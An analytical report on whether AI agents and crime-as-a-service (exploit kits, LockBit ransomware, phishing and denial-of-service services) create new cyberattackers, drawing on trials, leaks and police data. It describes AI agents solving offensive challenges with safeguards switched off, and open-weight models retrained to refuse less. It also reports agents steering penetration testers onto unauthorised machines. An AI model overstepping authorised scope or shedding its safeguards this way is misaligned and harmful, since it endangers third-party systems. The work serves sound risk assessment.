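Four weeks after publishing its trial, RAND published a second report on the same challenges, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that can run commands on a computer. Using the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity, and the researchers stepped in only to deal with stuck processes.

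Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code can now complete tasks that nearly all of the human participants failed. This is an inference, because the people using Claude Code were RAND researchers who knew that the challenges had solutions. A real novice might phrase the request badly, get a refusal, or give up when the program hangs. Still, the inference seems reasonable for tasks this self-contained, and chatbots can help with the installation.

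It is less clear how far the result extends to real companies. AISI tested models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise fully. Opus 4.6, which dealt easily with RAND's challenges, completed 9.8 steps on average, less than a third of the total, when it could process 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved models' performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Newcomers can therefore make up for some of their missing expertise by paying for more tokens.

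In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. This network had stronger security controls than the earlier one, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same result from these models.

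Safeguards on the best models protect only against people who have no good alternative. AISI estimated in 2026 that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. One of them, GLM-5.2, came out in June and performed as well on AISI's tasks as Opus 4.6, released in February, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. People who run a model privately can retrain it to refuse less, and no company monitors their use. Retraining takes some expertise, but one person can do it and share the result with everyone else.

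A November study suggests that the operator's skill still matters when the model is weaker and the task more open-ended. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses in a network. They paired participants by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running a Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Over eight hours, the people with AI reported more valid weaknesses and reached more machines, and more of them found weaknesses in the internal part of the network. The agent working alone never gained a foothold there, and a participant without AI got the highest individual score.

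These participants already had testing experience, so the study is better evidence about existing attackers than about whether new people become attackers. A model increases what existing attackers can do while it needs a capable person to steer it, and can help anyone once it doesn't. Yu and colleagues also found that people with AI strayed far more often onto machines outside the authorised scope. A tester who does that has, in a small way, started attacking systems without permission, apparently because the agent's suggestions led there or because nobody restrained the agent.

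Stronger agents also make uplift studies less informative about entry. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time regardless of who uses it, novices and experts in the AI group score about the same, and another trial can add little. Skill then no longer separates attackers from everyone else. The number of people able to attack is close to M, the total number of would-be attackers, and a study of task performance provides no information about M.

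Researchers can at least keep their results from going out of date so fast. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and describes emerging remedies, including standard task libraries and testing systems with recorded versions. With these, a team could repeat a trial on each new generation of models, as RAND did informally with its agents. The problem also arises in biology. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that the models in a 2025 biology trial had often given novices wrong advice.

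### From a success rate to a number of attackers

To turn trial results into a count of new attackers, an analyst still needs the number of would-be attackers, M, and the share of them who actually make an attempt. If t₀ and t₁ are the shares who try without and with AI, and c₀ and c₁ are the shares of those who succeed, then

*additional people who succeed = M × (t₁c₁ − t₀c₀)*

A trial estimates c₀ and c₁. Suppose again that AI raises success from 20% to 38%, and that 2% of would-be attackers try when they have no AI. The table shows the result for two assumed pools, first if the share who try stays at 2% and then if it doubles to 4%.

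| Would-be attackers | Added if 2% still try | Added if 4% try with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36 | 112 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,600 | 11,200 |

All four figures are consistent with the same 18-point trial result. A much larger trial would narrow the uncertainty about success by perhaps a factor of two or three, but the choice of pool changes the estimate by a factor of 100. Doubling the share who try also adds about twice as many people as the improvement in success does on its own. If AI mainly makes people more willing to try, a conventional uplift study would miss most of its effect.

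The trials also supply some of the reasons participants persist, including a clear goal, a set period in which to work and an assurance that the task is possible. In the study by Yu and colleagues, each participant also received 1,000 yuan for completing it. A beginner at home has none of these and may give up after twenty minutes, or may spend three months on a grudge. Researchers could test RAND's suggestion about motivation directly by letting participants stop whenever they liked without losing pay, then comparing how long people with and without AI kept going, although persisting with a lawful task is still quite different from committing a crime.

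Recruits also may not resemble would-be attackers. People who sign up for a hacking exercise may be more curious and better educated than the average aspiring fraudster, but also more law-abiding and less practised at getting around a model's refusals. It is hard to tell whether these differences together make studies overstate or understate uplift, and the answer could differ between fraud, vandalism and extortion.

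Researchers decide who gets AI in an experiment, but in ordinary life people choose whether to use it. Contests run by Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises, give some evidence of who does. In its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, while weaker teams mostly did not, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. An earlier contest compared 120 teams using agents with 958 human-only teams. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* that experienced teams gained a good deal from agents, while less-skilled teams did worse with them. The teams chose whether to use agents, so the difference may reflect who adopted them as much as what the agents did. The contests also attract people who already hack for sport, so the data would not include someone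 who first considered hacking after trying an agent. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that the people with the most to gain from a tool will adopt it first.

Trials leave out most of what makes crime risky, since participants don't face arrest and targets don't fight back. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes that evaluators often adapt their challenges from human competitions, where there is a solution for the player to find. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such defenders would probably stop more newcomers than professionals, since a beginner directing an agent may not notice signs that the attack has been detected. A trial without them may therefore overstate how many new attackers would succeed, even if it measures their technical progress correctly.

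Police and companies would have to supply the rest of the evidence. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and security analysts build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious cyber activity. With enough cases, investigators could begin to check whether the groups that gain most in trials are also turning up in attacks.

Participants without AI could use search engines in Meta's test and the open internet in the study by Che and colleagues. Neither group could buy ready-made tools from criminals, as many would-be attackers can, so both studies may overstate what AI makes newly feasible.

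## Did exploit kits bring in new attackers?

Would-be attackers could buy ready-made tools long before AI models could help them. An exploit kit was software that attacked the browsers of people who visited a web page. If the kit could use a flaw in a visitor's browser, it installed malware the attacker had chosen, usually without the visitor noticing. Kits let far more people attack browsers than could have written the software themselves. But most of the customers investigators have identified seem to have been criminals already, and nobody has counted how many customers were beginners.

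Exploit kits let different people do three jobs that had once gone together. The kit's author wrote and updated the exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. A supplier sent visitors to the kit by hacking popular websites or buying advertising space. The customer provided the malware and made money from the infected computers, for example by stealing bank passwords. Some services combined the first two jobs, so the customer only had to provide the malware and pay. In *EKHUNTER*, Eshete, Alhuzali and colleagues describe kits as "push-button" products with manuals and customer support.

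### From MPack to Angler

Three Russian programmers started testing MPack, one of the first widely sold kits, in June 2006 and were selling it within a few months. In The Register's *MPack developer on automated infection kit* (2007), one of them said the team got most of its exploits by improving on public reports or from people who passed on what they had found. The team sometimes bought exploits, and a previously unknown flaw in Internet Explorer cost about $10,000. The whole kit sold for a tenth of that. It came ready to install, according to Symantec's *MPack, Packed Full of Badness* (2007), but the buyer still had to find visitors.

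Customers could rent Blackhole, an exploit kit that went on sale in 2010, and run it on their own server or on one that its author had set up. Russian police arrested the author, Dmitry Fedotov, known as Paunch, in October 2013, and a Moscow court sentenced him to seven years in April 2016, the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2016) reported. Group-IB, a security company that helped the police, says he also sold a more exclusive kit called Cool.

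Angler then took over much of the market. According to Kaspersky, a closed Russian gang called Lurk had created it to spread its own banking malware, and began renting it to other groups in 2013. Threatpost reported that the gang was short of money to pay its staff. Unit 42, a security company's research arm, put the rent at a few thousand dollars a month. Check Point's *Inside Nuclear's Core* gave a similar price for a rival kit, Nuclear.

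| Kit | Price | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPack | $700 to $1,000 | One payment, with a year's support | The Register |
| Blackhole, customer's server | $700 for three months or $1,500 a year | Free updates during the rental | Krebs on Security |
| Blackhole, author's server | $200 a week or $500 a month | Author handled the hosting | Krebs on Security |
| Cool | $10,000 a month | Not available to beginners | Group-IB |
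| Angler | A few thousand dollars a month | Rental | Unit 42 |
| Nuclear | A few thousand dollars a month | Server and control panel included | Check Point |

If kits did bring in beginners, most of them probably arrived during the Blackhole years. A curious amateur might pay $200 for a week's rental, but few would pay thousands of dollars a month without a working way to earn it back.

The exploit kit trade collapsed in 2016. According to Check Point's *The Infamous Nuclear Exploit Kit Shuts Down*, Nuclear disappeared around 30 April, after researchers exposed its servers. Angler stopped in June, right after Russian police arrested 50 people connected to Lurk. By then, traffic to exploit kits had fallen 96% since April, according to Security Affairs' *Exploit kit traffic drops by 96% since April, what is happening?*.

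Browsers were also becoming harder to attack. Their makers had introduced automatic updates, isolated web pages from the rest of the computer, and begun to drop the add-ons that kits relied on, such as Java and Flash. These changes took years, so they can't explain a collapse within weeks, but they are probably why later kits never restored the trade to its former size.

### What the 2012 measurements show

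The best-known study of the trade, *Manufacturing Compromise* by Grier, Ballard and colleagues, comes from its middle years. The researchers started with 77,353 web addresses that Google's Safe Browsing had found infecting a test browser in spring 2012. These addresses led to 4,967 different malicious programs. The researchers collected another 5,341 programs from servers already known to run Blackhole or a kit called Phoenix.

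They ran the programs on isolated computers and grouped them by behaviour, such as which servers they contacted and what they displayed on screen. Analysts then matched the groups to known malware families. The researchers identified the kits by web address patterns that stayed the same from one customer's copy to the next. They left the second collection out of this count because it would have inflated the shares of Blackhole and Phoenix.

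Blackhole was behind 28% of the domains where a victim's route to infection began, and Incognito, the next most popular kit, was behind 10%. All kits combined accounted for more than 47%. Another 49% led straight to a malware file, and the researchers could not tell whether a kit had been involved. The paper's summary attributes 92% of malicious addresses to nine kits, but that figure includes these direct links, so about half is a safer estimate of the kits' share.

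Browser attacks delivered at least 32 malware families, including fake antivirus programs, password stealers and software that hijacked searches. Malicious email attachments delivered six, mostly worms nearly nine years old. Grier and colleagues conclude that a wide range of malware authors relied on the Blackhole exploit kit.

The number of malware families is a poor guide to the number of customers, though. One customer could spread several families, and many customers could spread the same one, because criminals also sold malware such as Zeus and SpyEye as kits. Grier and colleagues found that 77% of the domains using exploit kits served only one family each. Many separate customers, each with their own malware, could produce that result, but so could a few customers who each ran many domains. The median domain lasted only two and a half hours, so even a small operation would have used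 many.

### New people, or the same people?

Three things could have made browser attacks more common after exploit kits went on sale. People who could not attack browsers before may have started to. Existing browser attackers may have bought software they used to build, which changes who writes the software but not how many people attack. The same attackers may also have attacked more often because each attack took less work. Only the first of these would contradict the assumption that the attacker population is fixed.

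Nappa, Rafique and Caballero, in *Driving in the Cloud*, provide the best evidence on the number of separate customers. Over 11 months from March 2012, they tracked 488 servers running exploit kits. They grouped servers that shared web domains, settings or malware into 172 or 256 operations, depending on the grouping method. About 70% of the operations had a single server, which lasted 14 hours on average.

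Many of these operations appear to have been independent. Of the 32 that spread only Zeus, just three shared any control servers with another. The operators of the small ones are harder to identify. A server that vanished after 14 hours might have belonged to a beginner who gave up, a professional whose hosting company noticed it, or a larger operation. The researchers thought two of their groups, which spread the same ransomware, probably belonged to one gang.

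An operation could also involve many people. On a server run by a fake antivirus business, Nappa and colleagues found copies of the malware with 108 different tags, which identified the partners the business paid for infections. These partners could send visitors to the business's server without having a kit or server of their own, so a newcomer may have found this easier than renting Blackhole. There may have been fewer than 108 partners, since the researchers found one case where three tags belonged to the same partner.

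Group-IB reports that Blackhole alone had more than 1,000 customers. It also says that Fedotov had more than 1,000 chat contacts among "clients and partners", so the two figures may come from the same list. If his reported income of $50,000 a month had all come from renting out Blackhole, he would have had 100 customers paying $500 a month, about 214 paying $700 a quarter, or 400 paying $1,500 a year. Some of the money came from other services, so the number would be smaller. A total of 1,000 customers over three years is therefore plausible, but he probably didn't have that many at any one time.

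Published investigations suggest that these customers were mostly established criminals. The police also arrested several of Fedotov's major clients, whom Group-IB describes as well-known cybercriminals. According to Krebs on Security, most customers were using Blackhole to build networks of computers infected with Zeus or Citadel, malware that steals from bank accounts. Getting money out of a stolen account usually takes accomplices and a way to launder it, so this was unlikely to be many people's first crime. But police tend to pursue the largest customers, and beginners who earned little would rarely appear in court records. Group-IB's remark that beginners couldn't get Cool suggests that some beginners were using Blackhole.

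The later kits provide stronger evidence that a few attackers were attacking on a larger scale. Check Point found only 15 active control panels for Nuclear, one for each attacker renting it. In a month, these customers attacked 1.85 million computers and infected 184,568, an average of about 12,300 per customer. Cisco's research group, Talos, linked a significant amount of Angler activity to a single actor or group.

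MPack had shown the same pattern in 2007. Government Technology's *Malware Toolkit Could Have Affected 350,000 Web Pages* reported that researchers had located 41 servers collecting data from the kit's victims, while as many as 350,000 web pages may have been sending visitors to it. An analyst who inferred the number of attackers from the number of infected pages could have overestimated it by a factor of thousands.

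There is less evidence that customers had previously written their own exploits. Lurk created its own kit, but it became a seller rather than a customer. The typical Blackhole customer was more likely a bank thief who had spread malware by other means, such as email, or had paid someone else to infect computers. That person would be an existing attacker in a threat model of bank fraud but a newly enabled one in a threat model of browser attacks. Blackhole probably enabled hundreds of people to attack browsers, but it may have added few new bank thieves. Most of the growth in bank fraud could have come from existing thieves who reached more victims.

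### What a count of exploit writers would have missed

Exploit kits let people attack browsers who could not have written the exploits themselves. By 2007 three programmers were supplying dozens of servers, and by 2012 one author and his helpers probably had one to four hundred paying customers at a time. An analyst who estimated the threat in 2005 by counting the people able to write browser exploits would have missed most of these attackers, probably undercounting them by a factor of ten or more.

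The analyst would also have focused on the wrong obstacle, because the other steps were cheap once exploits could be rented. Middlemen paid website owners between $0.80 and $3 per thousand visitors, according to Grier and colleagues, and Blackhole infected roughly one visitor in ten. At those rates, 100,000 visitors would cost at most $300 and yield 10,000 infected computers. A month's rental would add $500, bringing the total to $800, or eight cents per computer. The middlemen would have charged customers more than they paid for the traffic, but the infections would have been cheap even at several times the price.

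Making money from an infected computer was now the scarce skill. An analyst could have prepared for this by also counting people who already had malware and a way to cash out, then asking what would happen if someone sold them exploits. Many of these people were probably stealing from bank accounts in 2005, so they would have appeared in fraud records but not in a list of exploit writers.

### How much depended on the author

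A rented kit stayed effective only if its author kept updating it, because its exploits stopped working as people patched their browsers. Updates reached customers fast. Nineteen days after the release of Blackhole 2.0, Nappa and colleagues could no longer find a live server running the old version. A single author could therefore improve every customer's attacks within weeks, but his arrest would leave them all without a supplier.

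Fedotov's arrest slowed the trade without ending it. His partner in buying exploits, known as J.P. Morgan, soon announced a budget of $450,000 for a new kit, more than double his previous one. The US Department of Justice later identified J.P. Morgan as one of the nicknames of Maksim Silnikau, a Belarusian. It has charged him with spreading Angler through online advertisements from October 2013, the month of Fedotov's arrest. That case is unresolved, and he was sentenced for a separate ransomware operation. Silnikau had been active on Russian-language crime forums since at least 2005, according to ThaiCERT's *Creator of Ransom Cartel Ransomware Sentenced to 16 Years in Prison* (2026). The Record reports that he is also believed to have developed Angler, which conflicts with Kaspersky's account that Lurk created it. In both accounts, the people who took over the trade after Fedotov's arrest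 were already experienced criminals.

Kit authors also limited growth through their business decisions. Cool's price and its exclusion of beginners meant fewer people had its exploits, which would have delayed their discovery and the patching of the flaws they used. A large customer base also made an author more conspicuous, and Group-IB traced Fedotov partly by studying his dealings with clients on criminal forums.

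Customers who lost access to a kit did not necessarily stop attacking. Group-IB reports that after Fedotov's arrest, criminals shifted from attacking browsers to sending malware by email. The arrest may have reduced the number of browser attackers for a while, but those who switched to email were still infecting computers.

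## How many people who joined ransomware services became effective attackers?

By February 2024, 194 affiliates had used LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware services. At least 119 of them attacked someone, but only about 80 seem to have collected a ransom. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and attackers often also steal data and threaten to publish it. Affiliates are customers of a ransomware service who carry out attacks and share the ransom with its operators.

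Exploit kits had supplied one step of an attack, while ransomware services supplied much of what follows a break-in. These services could have let many more people commit a lucrative crime.

### What affiliates still had to do

LockBit's operators wrote the ransomware, provided a separate copy for each victim, and ran the websites where affiliates negotiated with victims and published stolen data. They also supplied the decryptor, the program that unlocks files after payment. Sophos' *lockbit in action* reports that LockBit, unlike other services, let affiliates handle negotiations and payments themselves. Trend Micro's *lockbit attempts to stay afloat with a new version* reports that LockBit normally took 20% of the ransom, or 30 to 50% if it did the negotiating. An affiliate who was bad at negotiating could therefore pay for help out of the ransom.

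The work inside the victim's network was harder to hand over. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical attack. The affiliate gets in through a poorly protected remote-access system or with stolen passwords, then collects the passwords of more powerful accounts. The affiliate then maps the network, switches off antivirus software, deletes backups and copies out valuable files before launching the ransomware. Ready-made tools exist for many of these steps, but someone has to choose among them and notice when they fail. Affiliates also read stolen bank statements and insurance contracts to judge how much a victim could pay, and they had to launder their share of the ransom.

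Affiliates could skip the break-in by paying an access broker, a criminal who sells a way into a company's network. Traced payments to brokers rose from about $1 million in 2020 to $14 million, according to SANS, a security training organisation. The price of access meanwhile fell from about $1,400 to $439, according to *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, published by The Record. Victims paid about $820 million in ransoms in 2025, so payments to brokers equalled less than 2% of that total. Because access was cheap to buy, the main skill an affiliate still needed was probably taking control of the network.

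### From joining to getting paid

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) and its partners took over LockBit's systems in February 2024 in Operation Cronos. That May, the NCA published what it had learned about the affiliates in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*.

| Stage reached | Affiliates | Share of all affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Used LockBit's services | 194 | 100% |
| Built at least one attack | 148 | 76% |
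| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 61% |
| May have received a ransom | 80 | 41% |

Generating ransomware for a victim counted as building an attack, even if the affiliate never launched it. Forty-six affiliates never built an attack, and another 29 built attacks but never negotiated. Of the 119 who negotiated, 39 appear never to have received a ransom. The NCA concludes that up to 114 affiliates paid thousands to join and earned nothing.

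More than 80 affiliates may have earned something, since some may have settled with victims elsewhere to avoid giving LockBit its share. The security company Forescout suspects this happened in two later cases. Other affiliates may have joined too late to finish an extortion before the police intervened.

An affiliate can also be a group. TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years* reports an earlier NCA count of 187 "groups and individuals" who registered between January 2022 and February 2024. If many of the accounts belonged to teams, more than 194 people attacked through LockBit.

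The high share of affiliates who reached negotiations, 61%, can't be assumed to hold for would-be attackers in general, because these affiliates had already found LockBit, gained its trust and, in most cases, paid to join. LockBit's rules required a deposit of one bitcoin as an advance on its share of future ransoms. The count therefore excludes people who could not raise the money or did not expect to earn it back.

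LockBit later made joining much cheaper with a scheme that let people register for $777. In May 2025 someone hacked the website its affiliates used and published a database covering December 2024 to April 2025. Forescout found 3,693 invitations in the database but only 73 affiliate accounts. If each invitation went to a different person, about one in 50 got an account, though some people may have requested several invitations and others may have been researchers. Forescout could trace only 12 registration payments, but more than a third of the invitations used Monero, a cryptocurrency whose payments it could not verify.

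The 73 accounts amount to about 17 a month, compared with about eight a month in the NCA's earlier count. The lower fee may have helped, but returning affiliates also have to register with a relaunched service, so the count from the first months probably overstates the rate.

Few of the people with accounts seem to have earned much. Compass Security's *lockbit breach insights from a ransomware groups internal data* (2025) counted 35 affiliates working with LockBit and 208 conversations with victims. Victims replied in 97 of these conversations and paid in 16, which is 8% of all the conversations and about one in six of those with a reply. Forescout counted 19 payments. Compass Security warns that the data are too sparse for firm statistics, and LockBit's damaged reputation may have discouraged victims from paying.

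### Damage without income

A threat model that measures harm by ransom income would count no harm from the 39 affiliates who negotiated but were not paid. Those affiliates had still attacked someone, and a company that refuses to pay may lose days of work, spend heavily on rebuilding its systems and see its customers' data published.

An affiliate's income is a poor measure of the harm they cause, even when the victim pays. Forescout describes an affiliate called Iofikdis who asked a Chinese manufacturer for $15,000 and settled for $6,000. After LockBit's usual cut, Iofikdis would have made $4,800. The manufacturer still lost many of its files, because the decryptor didn't unlock them and Iofikdis mostly ignored its requests for help.

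The NCA's data suggest that some affiliates did far more harm than others, but the agency hasn't published the full distribution. Between June 2022 and February 2024, affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks and negotiated with at least 2,110 victims. That is an average of about 47 attacks for each affiliate who built any, and 18 victims for each who negotiated. LockBit announced that it had expelled an affiliate who attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, but the affiliate stayed and went on to build 127 attacks and negotiate with 50 victims, nearly three times the average on both counts.

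The 2025 leak shows more clearly how the money was divided. LockBit received about 4.96 bitcoin in commission on ransoms during those months. An affiliate called Swan brought in 4.22 of it, probably from a single ransom of about $2 million, and one called Christopher brought in 0.54 from nine attacks. These two of the 73 accounts produced about 96% of the commission that Forescout could trace. With so few payments, one large ransom can dominate the total, so the exact share would probably differ in another period.

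Attacks were spread more widely among affiliates than earnings were. LockBit's administrators had tagged five accounts, including Swan's and Christopher's, as "verified", a mark of trust. Forescout examined 20 attacks on organisations in critical sectors and found that four verified affiliates had carried out nine of them and six other affiliates the remaining eleven. The sample is small and selective, but it suggests that less trusted affiliates can cause much of the disruption while earning almost none of the money.

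### Were the recruits new to crime?

LockBit's administrators tagged 62 of the accounts in the leaked database as "newbie". The tag seems to have described their standing with LockBit rather than their criminal experience, so it doesn't establish that about 85% of its affiliates were new attackers.

Two newbies, Iofikdis and BaleyBeach, were already ransomware attackers when they joined LockBit. Iofikdis told a victim that he had moved to LockBit because his previous ransomware "was not perfect". BaleyBeach resumed an extortion that had begun under a rival service, RansomHub, and told the victim that RansomHub had closed.

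Castaño and colleagues matched usernames with those exposed in Operation Cronos and concluded that at least seven earlier members had returned. According to Hackread's *LockBit Leak Shows Affiliates Use Pressure Tactics, Rarely Get Paid*, many usernames in the leak were known from the earlier operation, and LockBit's leading affiliates had stayed much the same. Seven is more likely to be too low than too high, because username matching could miss members who had changed their names.

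A few people may have come from outside the ransomware trade. Castaño and colleagues found a victim's negotiator who asked how to join the "business" or attack other organisations. The negotiator may have been playing for time, but similar questions sometimes came after the victim had paid.

Nobody has published criminal histories for the 194 affiliates in the NCA's count. Some may have been bank thieves or access brokers who had never used ransomware, and a ransomware threat model should treat them as newly enabled. Others had switched from another ransomware service. The leak contains clear examples of people switching services and very few of people committing their first crime, though a first-time offender would have had little reason to tell a victim that it was their first.

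### Where affiliates went after the takedown

By May 2024, the NCA counted 69 active LockBit affiliates. The drop from 194 overstates the decline, because the larger figure includes everyone who had used the service over about two years, even the 46 who never built an attack. LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK fell by 73%, and the NCA judged that less sophisticated affiliates were carrying out the remaining attacks. The more skilled affiliates had probably found other ways to work.

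Many seem to have moved rather than quit. The Record's *Ransomware ecosystem fragmenting under law enforcement pressure and distrust* reports an assessment by Europol, the EU's police agency, that organised groups were developing their own ransomware from leaked tools to avoid relying on large services. Veterans had become wary after several police operations and an exit scam by another service, AlphV (also known as BlackCat), whose operators closed it and kept their partners' money. TRM Labs' *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem* also links the same people to several groups.

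US financial data fit this account. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) compiles reports from banks and other firms to the US Treasury's financial crime unit. Police disrupted AlphV in December 2023 and LockBit two months later. Reported incidents fell by only 2% between 2023 and 2024, from 1,512 to 1,476, while payments fell by a third, from about $1.1 billion to $734 million. If most affiliates of the two services had given up, incidents should have fallen much further, unless other attackers replaced them almost immediately.

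In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues are more optimistic about police action. They studied 17 groups that had active leak sites when police or other authorities intervened. Seven stopped, eight continued but typically with fewer victims, and two returned under a new name. They conclude that little crime moved elsewhere. However, they tracked groups rather than people. If a service closed and its affiliates joined an established rival, the researchers would count the group as stopped even though its affiliates were still attacking.

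Attackers still lose time and money to takedowns. S-RM (2025), a security consultancy, points out that groups have to rebuild their systems and reputations, which spares some victims in the meantime, and that affiliates become less willing to trust the services. Takedowns can also change who is able to join. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* found that services had begun to vet affiliates more strictly, which should make it harder for beginners to join. LockBit, by contrast, let anyone join for $777. Police pressure may therefore have limited newcomers to the weaker services.

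LockBit never fully recovered. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that it listed fewer victims in each quarter of 2026 and had dropped out of the top ten by the third quarter. Researchers cited in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggest that affiliates who had moved to LockBit's rivals chose to stay.

### More groups, but not more money

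Ransom payments grew from $220 million in 2019 to more than $983 million in 2021, according to *Showing the Receipts* (2024). In FinCEN's data, payments then fell to roughly $620 million in 2022 and rose 77% to a record of about $1.1 billion in 2023. Totals for 2024 and 2025 were below that peak, while the numbers of groups and claimed victims have risen to records.

| Period | Ransom payments | Attacks and groups |
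|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than $983 million | 1,403 incidents reported to FinCEN |
| 2022 | Roughly $620 million reported to FinCEN | 1,206 incidents reported to FinCEN |
| 2023 | More than $1 billion | 1,512 incidents reported to FinCEN |
| 2024 | $892 million | 1,476 incidents reported to FinCEN |
| 2025 | $820 million, which may rise above $900 million | Claimed attacks up 50%; as many as 85 active groups |
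| April to June 2026 | No annual total yet | 91 groups with claimed victims |
| July to September 2026 | No annual total yet | 117 groups; 2,830 claimed victims |

The payment totals for 2024 and 2025 come from the blockchain research company Chainalysis, as reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. These totals tend to rise as investigators trace more payments, and the 2024 total was initially $813 million. The counts for 2026 come from Check Point. Coker (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* that another tracker counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter, about 7% fewer than Check Point did.

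Payments per claimed attack fell by a third or more between 2024 and 2025. This could have happened because many inexperienced attackers joined and rarely got paid. It could also have happened without any change in who was attacking, if victims had better backups or had learned not to trust a thief's promise to delete stolen data.

The rise in claimed attacks is harder to interpret because groups usually list victims after negotiations fail, so the lists mostly leave out those who pay promptly. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, the share of victims who paid fell from 63% in 2024 to 29% in 2025, which means the share who refused rose from 37% to 71%. If groups had listed every victim who refused, their lists would have grown by about 90% with no additional attacks. In practice, some groups abandon attacks without publishing anything,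 and others list old or invented victims. Even so, claimed attacks could have risen by 50% with no increase in the number of attackers.

Counts of groups are also an unreliable measure of the number of attackers. Of the 117 groups that claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, 51 had claimed none in the second, and 42 of those had never appeared before. Of the 91 groups that claimed victims in the second quarter, 25 claimed none in the third. Some of the new names may belong to people from the groups that vanished, or to affiliates who left a large service to work for themselves. If a service with 100 affiliates split into ten groups, the number of groups would rise by nine, but the number of attackers would stay the same. Other new names may belong to real newcomers, including people with little skill who had AI write their ransomware.

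The ten largest groups' share of claimed victims fell from 71% in the first quarter of 2026 to 49% in the third. Smaller groups' share grew, but small groups have historically earned little. FinCEN identified 267 ransomware variants in reports covering 2022 to 2024. The ten that earned most took about $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion paid, an average of about $150 million each. The other 257 averaged a little over $2 million each.

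Chainalysis found that the median ransom payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), by the incident-response company Coveware, put the median at $400,000 in the third quarter of 2026 among victims the company had helped. If many newcomers had been collecting small ransoms, the median should have fallen, at least in the broader Chainalysis data. But the median excludes attacks that earned nothing, and nearly 80% of Coveware's cases ended without a payment.

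The payment totals therefore set a loose limit on how much newcomers have earned, but almost no limit on how many have attacked. To make a better estimate, investigators would have to track individuals from one group to the next by their usernames, digital wallets or working habits. Coveware attributed 6% of its cases to "lone wolves" with no group, who would be especially hard to track.

At least a few of the attackers are probably too young to have come from the older services. Pogorelec reports that in 2026, Spanish and German police broke up the ransomware group KillSec and arrested three people. One, a suspected operator, was 16 and would have been about nine when LockBit began.

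## Who bought phishing kits and denial-of-service attacks for hire?

Phishing services have had thousands of paying customers, and police have seized databases with more than three million accounts at websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. The ransomware group LockBit, by comparison, had 194 affiliates. Both products required much less of the buyer than ransomware did. The denial-of-service market is the clearest evidence that a product can create attackers, because many of its customers seem to have been young people with very little technical skill.

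The totals may overstate the number of buyers and attackers, though, because some people who registered accounts may never have paid, and some who paid may never have attacked anyone.

### Phishing services and their customers

A phishing kit is a copy of a login page, such as a bank's, with code that sends whatever a visitor types to the person who put the page online. At first, users of these kits had to find a server themselves. Later, services supplied the hosting and updates for a monthly fee, so customers had little to do except get victims to visit the page.

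LabHost, one of the largest phishing services, appeared in 2021. Customers paid an average of $249 a month to choose from more than 170 fake sites, according to Digital Watch's *Coordinated global investigation brings down phishing service LabHost*. LabHost also gave them a tool that captured banks' one-time login codes in real time. Police shut the service down in April 2024 and arrested 37 people.

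Estimates of the number of customers of the phishing service differ by a factor of five. The Record reports Europol's figure of about 10,000 users worldwide. London's Metropolitan Police, which led the investigation, counted 2,000 registered users who were paying a subscription, according to KTVZ's *Police take down $249-a-month global phishing service used by 2,000 hackers*.

LabHost's income fits 2,000 paying users better than 10,000. The service received about $1.17 million in all, enough for roughly 4,700 months of subscription at the average fee of $249 a month. If 10,000 people had each paid for one month, it would have received almost $2.5 million. If 2,000 people paid, they subscribed for a little over two months each on average, and LabHost had only about 160 paying customers at a time. The police may have missed some payments, but they would have had to miss more than half for all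 10,000 users to have paid for even one month.

Customers can do a lot of damage in two months. Trend Micro, which helped the police, links LabHost's users to more than 40,000 fraudulent sites, or about 20 per paying customer. The service collected 480,000 card numbers, about 240 per paying customer. Individual customers probably varied widely around these averages. Computer Weekly reports that 70,000 people in the UK alone entered their details. The police told about 800 users that they knew the users' identities and what they had been doing, according to Security Boulevard's *LabHost Phishing Platform is Latest Target of International Law Agencies* (2024).

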